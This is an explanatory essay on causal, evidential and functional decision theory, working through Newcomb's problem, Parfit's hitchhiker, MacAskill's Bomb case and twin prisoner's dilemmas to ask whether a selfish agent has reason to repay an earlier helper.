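# Decision theories for cooperating with predictable agents and for repaying earlier helpers

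## Background: single encounters, predictors and three theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes of its choices. Game theory extends this to agents whose outcomes depend on one another's choices. Some theorists now hold that a purely selfish agent can have good reason to keep an unenforceable bargain, because others predict its behaviour before they decide how to treat it.

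Suppose a woman gives a year's savings to a stranger whose venture will probably fail. If it succeeds, he will be so rich and powerful that no court could make him repay her. They sign nothing, they do not expect to meet again, and nobody else knows about the money. The venture succeeds. He cares only about himself, and he can either send her a generous share of his fortune or keep all of it. Does he have any reason to pay her?

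The standard answer is no, because the helper has already given her help and paying her now cannot add to it. The case for yes rests on her earlier decision to help. If she helped because she correctly judged that the payer would pay her, then he owes his fortune partly to being someone who pays. Theories of rational choice disagree about whether this still gives him a reason to pay once he has the money.

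### Expected utility and two test problems

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that a rational agent maximises expected utility, as Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, supposing she performs that act, and adds up the results:

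EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, supposing the act) × U(outcome)

A $5 raffle ticket with a one-in-ten chance of a $100 prize therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × $95 − 0.9 × $5 = $5, for someone who values every dollar equally. The theories disagree about what "supposing" means. Every reading gives the same answer for a raffle ticket, but the readings can give different answers when the choice involves other people who forecast or resemble the chooser.

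In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

One way to read these numbers is that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Defecting therefore leaves a player better off by 1 whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that defection dominates. But two players who both defect get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating. The dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out at the RAND Corporation in 1950.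 The helper and the payer are in much the same position, except that she moves first and he moves after the help has arrived.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a chooser faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the chooser would one-box. Nothing can now change what the boxes hold.

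The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In a prisoner's dilemma between two similar people, each player's cooperation puts a million in the other's opaque box, and each is tempted to take an extra thousand by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez for arguments that the two problems differ significantly.

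### What the three theories recommend

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that this holds even when the act is a sign of bad things it does not cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, a CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of herself, because her choice has no effect on the copy's. In Newcomb's problem, she takes both boxes because, if p is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is.

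According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An EDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player will match the agent's choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 2q − 1 and defecting 2 − 2q, so an EDT agent cooperates only when q is above 75%.

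Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose the output of her decision procedure that has the best results, counting its effects everywhere that someone runs or predicts the procedure. Against a copy of herself, she cooperates, because both players will make the same choice and get 1 each if they cooperate or 0 each if they defect. She also takes only one box, leaving box A behind, because an accurate predictor will have foreseen and rewarded that choice. Against a player whose choice has no connection with hers, she defects, as agents following the other theories do.

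Rationality alone does not guarantee that two players will choose alike. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online primer, maintains that any two fully rational players must reach the same decision and should therefore cooperate. But as a commenter replied, two rational agents can have different goals and run quite different procedures. An argument for cooperation therefore has to show first that the players' decisions are connected.

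EDT and FDT agree about both problems, so a different problem is needed to separate them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a world in which smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, cancer. The pleasure of smoking is worth $1,000, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading, an EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because smoking doesn't affect whether they have it. For FDT, this case differs from Newcomb's problem because a lesion doesn't reason about what the agent will decide, as the predictor does. Some theorists deny that EDT goes wrong here. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that EDT and CDT give the same advice about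 the lesion. One argument for this view is that an agent who notices her own craving already has the evidence of a lesion, and smoking adds no more.

The obvious argument against CDT is that one-boxers usually get a million dollars and two-boxers a thousand. Defenders of CDT accept these figures but don't think they refute the theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers a version with two transparent boxes. He argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though people who take both mostly end up poorer. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a predictor could do this, for example by enriching only agents who always pick the alphabetically first option, and that nobody would adopt that rule as a result. But they answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she foresees,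 not to how the agent decides on it, and any agent can perform that act.

Both sides are partly answering different questions. Before the predictor arrives, a causal theorist would also like to be a one-boxer. The two sides disagree about what to do after the predictor has gone, which is also when the payer in the opening story must decide.

### Policies, precommitment and subjunctive dependence

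A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent would do in each situation it might face. A café owner who replaces spilled drinks but never refunds finished ones has a policy even on days when nobody spills anything, and regular customers act on it. The payer's policy covers what he would do if he became rich, and the helper has to act on her opinion of what that is while he is still poor. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, though their paper mostly works with single acts. An agent is updateless if she chooses the policy that looked best before she made her present observations and then keeps to it. *LessWrong's Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the discussion site where much of this work appeared, also defines the best policy by the agent's prior beliefs.

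Precommitment means binding oneself in advance so that a later temptation makes no difference, as when someone hands over her car keys before her first drink. A CDT agent would sign a binding promise to one-box if she could do so before the predictor made the forecast, because signing would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She would refuse to sign a binding promise not to smoke, because it wouldn't affect whether she has the lesion. But if she never had the chance to sign the promise to one-box, she takes both boxes. An FDT agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, whether or not she had the chance.

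*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post of July 2026, recasts this as something like cooperating with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same, but the reason for them now lies outside decision theory proper. This makes the advice sound less strange. It also makes a sceptic's objection easier to see, which is that although the payer would gladly have signed a contract when he needed the money, it does not obviously follow that he should now behave as if he had.

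Subjunctive dependence is the link between two events that depend on the same computation, whether or not one causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows it too, because both results depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the second would still be pink if the first were green.

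People's reasoning can be linked in this way too, though more roughly. Suppose a friend orders your lunch before you arrive. If she thinks through the menu as you would, she carries out an approximate version of your deliberation. If she knows only that most people here have the soup, her order may well be right, but it has no such link to your reasoning.

A fixed procedure with a fixed input can give only one output, so an FDT agent who asks what would happen if her procedure gave a different output is supposing something logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, noting that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may prove false.

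### Four reasons to keep a bargain

People often keep unenforceable bargains, and existing theories can usually explain why. Often they expect to meet again. Suppose that two players cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for good, and that the chance of a further round is always d. With the payoffs in the table, a defector gets 2 once and then nothing, while a steady cooperator gets 1 in every round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − d). Cooperation therefore pays as long as d is at least one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's study. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) extends the point to Newcomb's boxes, arguing for taking one box if the game repeats indefinitely and both if it happens once.

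Reputation works through third parties. Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a game that he ran by post and telephone in 1983. He asked twenty friends to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and each friend's choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a lone defector would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the six, Charles Brenner, said he did not want to "go on record in an international journal as a defector". Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation does in repeated play, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round and defected.

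Other people cooperate because they care about the other party or about behaving decently. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Hofstadter that he would feel better spending $3 from cooperating than $10 from defecting. Such concern changes the payoffs. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so anyone who values the other's gains more than half as much as her own does better by cooperating and no longer faces a dilemma. Experimenters have found that real twins cooperate more often than strangers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nothing suggests the twins reason about copies. Affection seems the more likely explanation.

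The opening story excludes all of this. The payer will not see the helper again, nobody is watching, and he does not care what becomes of her. The only possible reason left for paying is that she may have helped only because she foresaw that he would. Under CDT and EDT, this is no reason to pay, because paying now neither causes anything he wants nor brings him good news. It is a reason only under logical decision theory, the family that includes FDT. Derek Parfit's story of a stranded traveller is an example. A driver rescues the traveller only if she foresees that he will pay her afterwards. Even under logical decision theory, the helper's forecast has to depend on what the payer would really do. If she would have helped him anyway, his willingness to pay gained him nothing. People do repay old favours, but this is weak evidence for the theory, because habit, affection and concern for reputation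 would produce most of the same payments.

### Where the idea came from

Hofstadter gave an early version in 1983, which he called "superrationality". If players recognise that they all reason alike, and count on one another to recognise it, they should see that they will all choose alike, just as two schoolchildren in different counties both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. In the same decade David Gauthier, in *Morals by agreement*, defended morality as a rational constraint on the pursuit of self-interest. His "constrained maximisers" escape prisoner's dilemmas by cooperating conditionally. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) describes the claim that self-interested agents would choose this disposition as the most sceptically received part of his programme, and criticises him for never specifying a mechanism for acquiring it. Computer programs made such a mechanism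 easier to picture. Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) imagined an AI that knows its own source code and picks its output by asking what would follow in every program that runs the same code or something logically equivalent. This became the founding statement of updateless decision theory, though Dai did not yet use that name, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Yudkowsky proposed a related "timeless" theory in 2010, and his 2017 paper with Soares introduced FDT to academic philosophers. Theories in this family still differ over how much weight an agent should give her observations and how to imagine a different output. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski treats both questions as live debates, but reports near-agreement among people who have thought hard about the subject that an agent controls the policy of everyone who sufficiently resembles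 her.

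## Choosing a policy that others can predict

To follow FDT, an agent has to work out what would happen if her decision procedure gave one output rather than another. Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for doing this:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E[ V | do( "FDT(P, G, x)" = a ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| x | What the agent has observed | Nothing that bears on the choice |
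| P | Her beliefs, expressed as probabilities | The predictor is right 99% of the time |
| G | A graph whose arrows show what depends on what | Her act and the prediction both depend on her procedure's output |
| A, a | The available actions, and any one of them | Take one box, or take both |
| V | The utility of the outcome | The money she leaves with |
| E | The average, weighted by probability | Her expected winnings |
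| "FDT(P, G, x)" | A variable in her model for the output of her own procedure, given these inputs | "One box" or "two boxes" |
| do( … = a ) | Set a variable to a, ignore whatever normally determines it, and recalculate everything that depends on it | Suppose that the procedure outputs "one box", then that it outputs "two boxes" |
| argmax | Pick the action that makes the expression largest | Pick the choice with the higher expected winnings |

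For each option, the agent supposes that her procedure outputs it, changes everything in her picture of the world that depends on that output, and works out how well she would do on average. She then takes the option with the best average result.

The formula refers to itself, since the agent's model includes a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing. This is harmless because she only needs a name for the result and doesn't have to know it in advance.

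The do operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, and a CDT agent uses it too. She maximises E[ V | do(act = a), x ], which differs from the FDT formula in two ways. First, she changes only her physical act and the things it would cause. Second, she takes x as given, so she has made the same observations in every scenario she considers. In the FDT formula, x appears only inside the name of a variable. An FDT agent's observations determine which of her procedure's outputs she is choosing, but she still considers scenarios in which she would have seen something else. The second difference has no effect in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing relevant before she chooses, but it matters a great deal to someone who owes money for a rescue that has already happened.

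### Newcomb's problem step by step

An FDT agent starts by drawing the graph. One arrow runs from her procedure's output to her act, because she will do whatever the procedure outputs. Another runs from the output to the prediction, because the predictor has worked out what the procedure would output. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the box's contents and her act determine her winnings.

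She then sets the output to "one box". Box B is full with probability 0.99, so she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. When she sets the output to "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same two numbers, but an FDT agent lets the contents vary with her choice only because her graph has an arrow connecting them.

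She should not change her mind when she sees how the calculation ends, even though she is then nearly certain that box B is full and there is another $1,000 next to it. Switching to both boxes would make sense only if her act could change while her procedure's output stayed the same. If her reasoning ended in "take both", it would also have ended that way when the predictor worked through it, and box B would probably be empty. She can accept this without believing that anything travels backwards in time.

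The predictor can be much less accurate than this. Suppose that she is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is better when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000

p > 0.5005

An accuracy of just over 50.05% is therefore enough. The threshold is low because the prize in box B is a thousand times the prize in box A. If the predictor put only $10,000 in box B, she would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

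However, a predictor's accuracy can be misleading. If 99% of people two-box, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone will be right 99% of the time, but nobody can gain by one-boxing. The case for one-boxing depends on how much more likely box B is to be full if the agent one-boxes than if she two-boxes. With the standard prizes, that difference must be more than a tenth of a percentage point for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff.

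An FDT agent takes both boxes if her decision procedure makes no difference to their contents. Suppose that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B. The graph then has no arrow from the agent's procedure to the contents, so the chance that the box is full is one half whether she takes one box or both. One-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000.

Many real predictions are harder to classify. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She does better than chance without doing anything like the chooser's reasoning. An FDT agent would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT agents would two-box in most versions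 of the problem that was supposed to motivate their theory. Demski suggested to him that defenders of FDT could accept this. That seems right, since one-boxing wouldn't change the chooser's nationality, on which the prediction is based. But accepting it narrows the theory, because a predictor's good record then gives an agent no reason to one-box unless the predictions depend on how she herself would reason.

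### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did, but the payer in the opening story and the traveller in Parfit's story both know they have already been helped when they decide whether to pay. Parfit's traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers him a lift to the city for $1,000, which he would have to withdraw from a cash machine there. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she is good at telling whether people mean their promises, and she takes him only if she thinks he will pay. Dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

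Once in the city, neither a CDT traveller nor an EDT traveller would see any reason to pay. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

An FDT traveller compares a policy of paying with a policy of refusing. In the original version the driver is right 99% of the time, but suppose that she is right only 70% of the time. If a free ride counts as 0, the two policies are worth:

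Paying: 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700

Refusing: 0.3 × $0 + 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) = −$700,000

Topper (2020) gets the same figures in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. The policy of paying costs the traveller at most $1,000 and cuts his chance of dying in the desert from 70% to 30%.

For a driver who is right with probability p, paying is the better policy when

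−1,000 × p − 1,000,000 × (1 − p) > −1,000,000 × p

p > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025

| Driver's accuracy | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | −$10,990 | −$990,000 |
| 70% | −$300,700 | −$700,000 |
| 50% | −$500,500 | −$500,000 |

The break-even accuracy, 50.025%, is even lower than in Newcomb's problem because the traveller pays only if the driver has rescued him, whereas a one-boxer gives up $1,000 whether or not box B is full.

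If the driver is right 70% of the time, the policy of paying is worthwhile only up to a price of about $571,000. If she asks for more, even a traveller who fully accepts FDT does better to refuse and hope she wrongly predicts that he will pay.

Topper compares this to reputation. In ordinary game theory, a player who cheats someone loses the trust of others later. If the driver can partly see what the traveller is going to do, a traveller who plans to cheat her in the city loses her trust while they are still in the desert.

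### Paying once the rescue is over

These figures are the values of the two policies while the traveller is still in the desert. Once he is in the city, he knows that the driver took him, so paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth $0. He can accept that she read him accurately and that her decision depended on how he would reason now. But if he considers only scenarios in which he is already in the city, neither fact gives him a reason to pay.

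*Operationalizing FDT*, a recent attempt to turn the theory into usable instructions, traces the difficulty to the do operation. In an ordinary causal graph, whatever depends on an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have seen it yet. But in the traveller's graph, "I am in the city" depends on "my procedure outputs 'pay'", and he has already seen that he is in the city. If he holds this fixed, changing the output changes only his bank balance. To get the answer "pay", he has to set aside every observation that depends on the output, which makes him updateless, and then ask what would follow from each output.

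Yudkowsky and Soares get the same result for a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees both boxes full asks what her procedure should output in that situation. If it outputs "one box", she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, where the last term covers the chance that the predictor mispredicts her choice and leaves box B empty. If it outputs "two boxes", she expects $11,000. She therefore takes only the $1,000,000, even though she can see the $1,000 in the other box.

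Most people find this much stranger than paying the driver, although the two problems have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the moral overtones of the hitchhiker story may explain the difference, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays the person who saved his life. If so, the widespread feeling that he should pay is weak evidence for FDT, because many people may just think he owes the driver the money.

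Updateless agents learn from experience. MacAskill describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, having tried both, prefers hummus. He argues that she should order avocado if her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs. Demski replied that she uses those beliefs to judge a whole policy, which can specify different orders depending on what she finds out. Even before she tasted either sandwich, "order whichever I turn out to like" was a better policy than "order avocado". The traveller can likewise use what he learns about where the cash machine is, but he still gives weight to the possibility that the driver would have left him behind.

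The case would be different if he had bound himself in advance, for instance by giving the driver his bank card and PIN before they set off, because he would then have no way to avoid paying. Binding oneself takes foresight and opportunity, and often costs money. Topper finds it odd that a rational agent should have to pay to have fewer options, as a CDT agent sometimes does. An updateless traveller pays the driver without being bound, even if he had never thought about deserts or drivers before his car broke down.

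Being updateless also helps when binding comes too late. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes a predictor who forecasts an agent's choice before the agent is born. A CDT agent takes both boxes even if she can bind herself whenever she likes, because nothing she does can influence the forecast. An FDT agent takes one box, provided that the forecast depends on how she reasons.

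### Supposing that a mathematical truth is false

The formula takes the graph as given. A graph for the hitchhiker is easy to draw, but the theory still lacks a general account of what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it cannot give.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that an FDT agent can sensibly suppose that her procedure has an output it does not in fact have. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime number, in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If an agent whose procedure outputs "one box" supposed in this way that it outputs "two boxes", she could conclude that box B is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square. Schwarz adds that her probabilities would be incoherent, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic while denying something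 that follows from it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Joyce's theorem, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference and belief, applies to FDT as well, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* argues more narrowly that FDT doesn't specify what depends on what, though it accepts that logicians can model impossible suppositions. Suppose, for example, that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If we take this literally and subtract 1048 from both sides, 6288 is not equal to itself, and it soon follows that no number is. But we could also take it to mean that the plus sign stands for a slightly different operation. An agent who imagines her procedure giving a different output faces the same ambiguity.

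Even the claim that two systems are running the same procedure may have no definite meaning. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints the same digits as ours but adds a minus sign where ours has none and omits it where ours has one. If the sign means "positive" there, the two calculators are doing the same sums in different notation, but if it means "negative", they are computing different things. We can't settle which is true by examining the machines, because it depends on how people read the display. MacAskill says FDT is only a "promissory note" until someone explains when one process depends on another in the relevant way.

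Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents also imagine impossible things. A CDT agent who takes both boxes from an infallible predictor believes that if she had taken only box B, she would have left with nothing, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. This example shows that FDT is not the only theory that requires agents to imagine the impossible, but it does not explain how they should do so.

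*Operationalizing FDT* tries to fill the gap by borrowing a method from the study of causes. Wet streets and open umbrellas tend to go together, but among rainy days alone, or dry days alone, they may not. Statisticians use patterns like this to work out which things depend on which. An agent who is unsure about some logical facts can look for the same patterns in her own probabilities. She guesses which facts depend on which, checks whether her probabilities fit the guess, and revises it until they do. If she already knows the facts, her probabilities are all close to 0 or 1 and show no pattern. She then has to reconstruct her earlier uncertainty, or check whether the shortest arguments for two facts share steps.

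Once she has a graph, she applies the version of the do operation under which the traveller paid. She also never updates her beliefs on what she observes. If she did, she might count her copies twice, first by becoming more confident that she is in a world with many of them, and again by treating what they all do as a result of her decision.

With this method, an agent can check and correct her ideas about what depends on what. But she still starts from a guess, which according to the post a proper formalisation would not need. More than one graph can fit the same pattern. A commenter pointed out that looking for shared steps might reveal when one fact supports another, but not when it counts against another. The post also leaves open whether the agent should ignore whatever normally determines her output, as the do operation requires, or take it into account, as an EDT agent would.

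The problem is less serious when one agent faces one predictor. Demski, replying to MacAskill, argues that the updateless rule is perfectly clear in such cases, because the agent can list the possible policies and pick the one with the highest expected utility according to her prior beliefs. For the traveller's figures, we needed only the probability that the driver rescues someone who would pay and the probability that she rescues someone who would not. We could estimate both by watching her at work, without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz similarly asks why an agent can't suppose that she is the kind of person who makes a certain choice, since there could easily be such people. This is enough to defend the theory's advice to the traveller. But Demski grants that it doesn't settle what to do when several agents reason about one another, or when an agent is unsure what follows from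 what she knows.

### A policy that leads to disaster

The best-known objection to the theory's advice is MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means slowly burning to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, predicted that the agent would take Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict the agent's choices again.

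An FDT agent takes Left even when she sees a bomb there, and burns to death. If this is her policy, the predictor will almost certainly leave the box empty, and she will save $100. The policy kills her once in 10²⁴ times, so it is the better policy unless avoiding this death is worth more to her than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶.

MacAskill says this breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect: an agent who knows the exact outcome of each option should choose the best one. CDT and EDT agents both pay the $100.

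As a commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out, he doesn't say what the simulated agent in the story sees. If she sees an empty box, the real agent can have the policy "take Left if it is empty and Right if there is a bomb in it". The predictor will foresee that she takes Left, and if a bomb turns up by mistake, she can still save herself. An updateless agent is in trouble only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

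In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nothing like this will ever happen to him again. An FDT agent refuses to pay, because blackmailers seldom bother with people they expect to refuse. Schwarz calls FDT's advice "insane", because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

But refusing is the better policy only against a very good predictor. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. Refusing to pay $1 is then the better policy only if she mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. If she demands $1,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the limit is one in a thousand. Schwarz himself doesn't think the example proves much, since neither side can show that it is right from premises the other accepts.

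In both cases the disaster happens only because a good predictor has made a rare mistake. Schwarz also gives an example that doesn't depend on a mistaken prediction. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, so he has them and is miserable. A CDT agent in his position would remain childless and be happier.

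In response to the Bomb case, Demski argues that the story includes a failure rate, which makes sense only if things could have gone differently. Demski concludes that we should judge a policy by how it does across all of these possibilities. MacAskill sees no reason to judge an agent's choice by how she would have done in situations she knows she isn't in.

*functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 reply to another critic, calls Bomb a contrived relative of Parfit's hitchhiker. The comparison has some merit, because the traveller in the city also knows exactly what each option will bring and takes the worse one. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's rule without exceptions has to say that the traveller should keep his money.

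But the traveller is usually alive because of his policy, and much better off than if he had been someone who wouldn't pay. The agent in front of the bomb has gained nothing from her policy, and now it will kill her. It would be reasonable to think that people should bear the burdens of a policy that has benefited them, but not that they should die for one that only might have. The payer in the opening story is like the traveller in this respect. But the updateless rule doesn't make this distinction, so anyone who uses it to show that he should pay must also accept what it implies about the bomb.

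### Keeping a commitment that one never made

Under the commitment reading of the theory proposed in July 2026, people should make a single, general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The traveller then pays for the same sort of reason that people get up early because they resolved to the night before. The agent in front of the bomb takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. According to the post, this is still counterintuitive and may be psychologically impossible to carry out.

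This reading gives up the claim that paying is rational in the usual sense. MacAskill reaches a similar view while defending CDT. He says we can use CDT to evaluate people's characters as well as their actions. It may then be best to be the kind of person who pays the driver, even though paying is irrational.

Both views help explain why someone might pay, and why it might be good for him to be the kind of person who does. But they give someone without such a commitment or character no reason to pay.

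Meacham's earlier account does apply to him. Meacham was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who showed that CDT and EDT agents can do very badly even when nobody is predicting them. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which would lower her utility by 10 units. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all, and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

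Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that there is nothing wrong with Eve's decision theory. She just needs a way to bind herself to stop. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying that she would be fine in a different situation, which is no help in the one she is in. He describes a rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory, that tells agents to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. The agent ranks complete strategies, which specify an act for every decision she might ever face:

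Value of strategy S = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, ic(w : S) is how likely w is according to her initial beliefs, supposing that she follows S, and iu(w) is how much she initially valued w. She then does what the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. Meacham stresses that this requires no willpower, foresight or prior commitment. The rule would therefore apply to a payer who had never thought about commitment until he was rich.

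But Meacham's rule also has problems, several of which he acknowledges. One is deciding what counts as the agent's initial beliefs. Using the first beliefs she ever had would be arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the ones she ought to have had before she had any evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone should start from the same beliefs. This could matter to the traveller, because if his initial beliefs made it very unlikely that anyone could tell an honest promise from a lie, the best strategy might be not to pay.

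The rule also ranks strategies as if the agent were sure to follow them. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of his local bar but expects to start drinking if he goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule he should go.

Finally, the rule leaves open what "supposing that she follows S" means. On an evidential reading, the agent leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent, as an FDT agent does. By the same reasoning, she takes Left, the box with the bomb in it. The commitment reading makes the Bomb case easier to accept because it no longer implies that taking Left is rational. This version of Meacham's rule can imply that an uncommitted payer should pay only if it also implies that taking Left is rational.

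## Cooperating with copies and similar agents

The driver in Parfit's story has to forecast what the traveller will do. But two agents' choices can be connected without any forecast, because both decide in the same way. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of herself.

The agent's copy has the same beliefs and goals, uses the same decision procedure and reads the same description of the game. If the procedure is deterministic, both must make the same choice, so of the four cells in the payoff table, the agent can reach only the two where they act alike. She cannot get the tempting payoff of 2, because that would require her to defect while her copy cooperated.

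Chance makes this less tidy. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same model share a probability of cooperating and may still act differently. If that probability is p, each run can expect

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 + (1 − p)² × 0 = p

The mixed outcomes can now occur, but each run is as likely to lose from them as to gain. Both runs still do best on average when p is 1.

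### How EDT and FDT reach cooperation

An EDT agent cooperates with her copy because her own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, and an FDT agent cooperates because both acts are outputs of one procedure. The two theories can recommend different acts when the agent knows a lot about herself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, describes an agent who has run experiments on herself and knows exactly how likely she is to cooperate. If that probability is 60%, her copy has a 60% chance of cooperating whatever she does, so her own act gives her no new evidence and EDT recommends defecting. If she instead knows that she always makes the same choice in this game, but not which choice it is, her act reveals what her copy does and EDT recommends cooperating.

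Most agents are somewhere in between. Suppose an agent thinks that she and her copy each have the same unknown probability of cooperating, and she considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. If she cooperates, she should put the chance that her copy cooperates at two thirds, and if she defects, at one third. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3, and defecting is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3. So an EDT agent can defect against an exact copy of herself merely because her choice is weak evidence about the copy's.

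An FDT agent who had run the same experiments would cooperate anyway, because applying the do operation means setting aside what she knows about her procedure's usual output. Parfit's traveller similarly had to set aside the fact that he was already in the city, so any objection to that step can also be raised here.

### Superrationality and the causal reply

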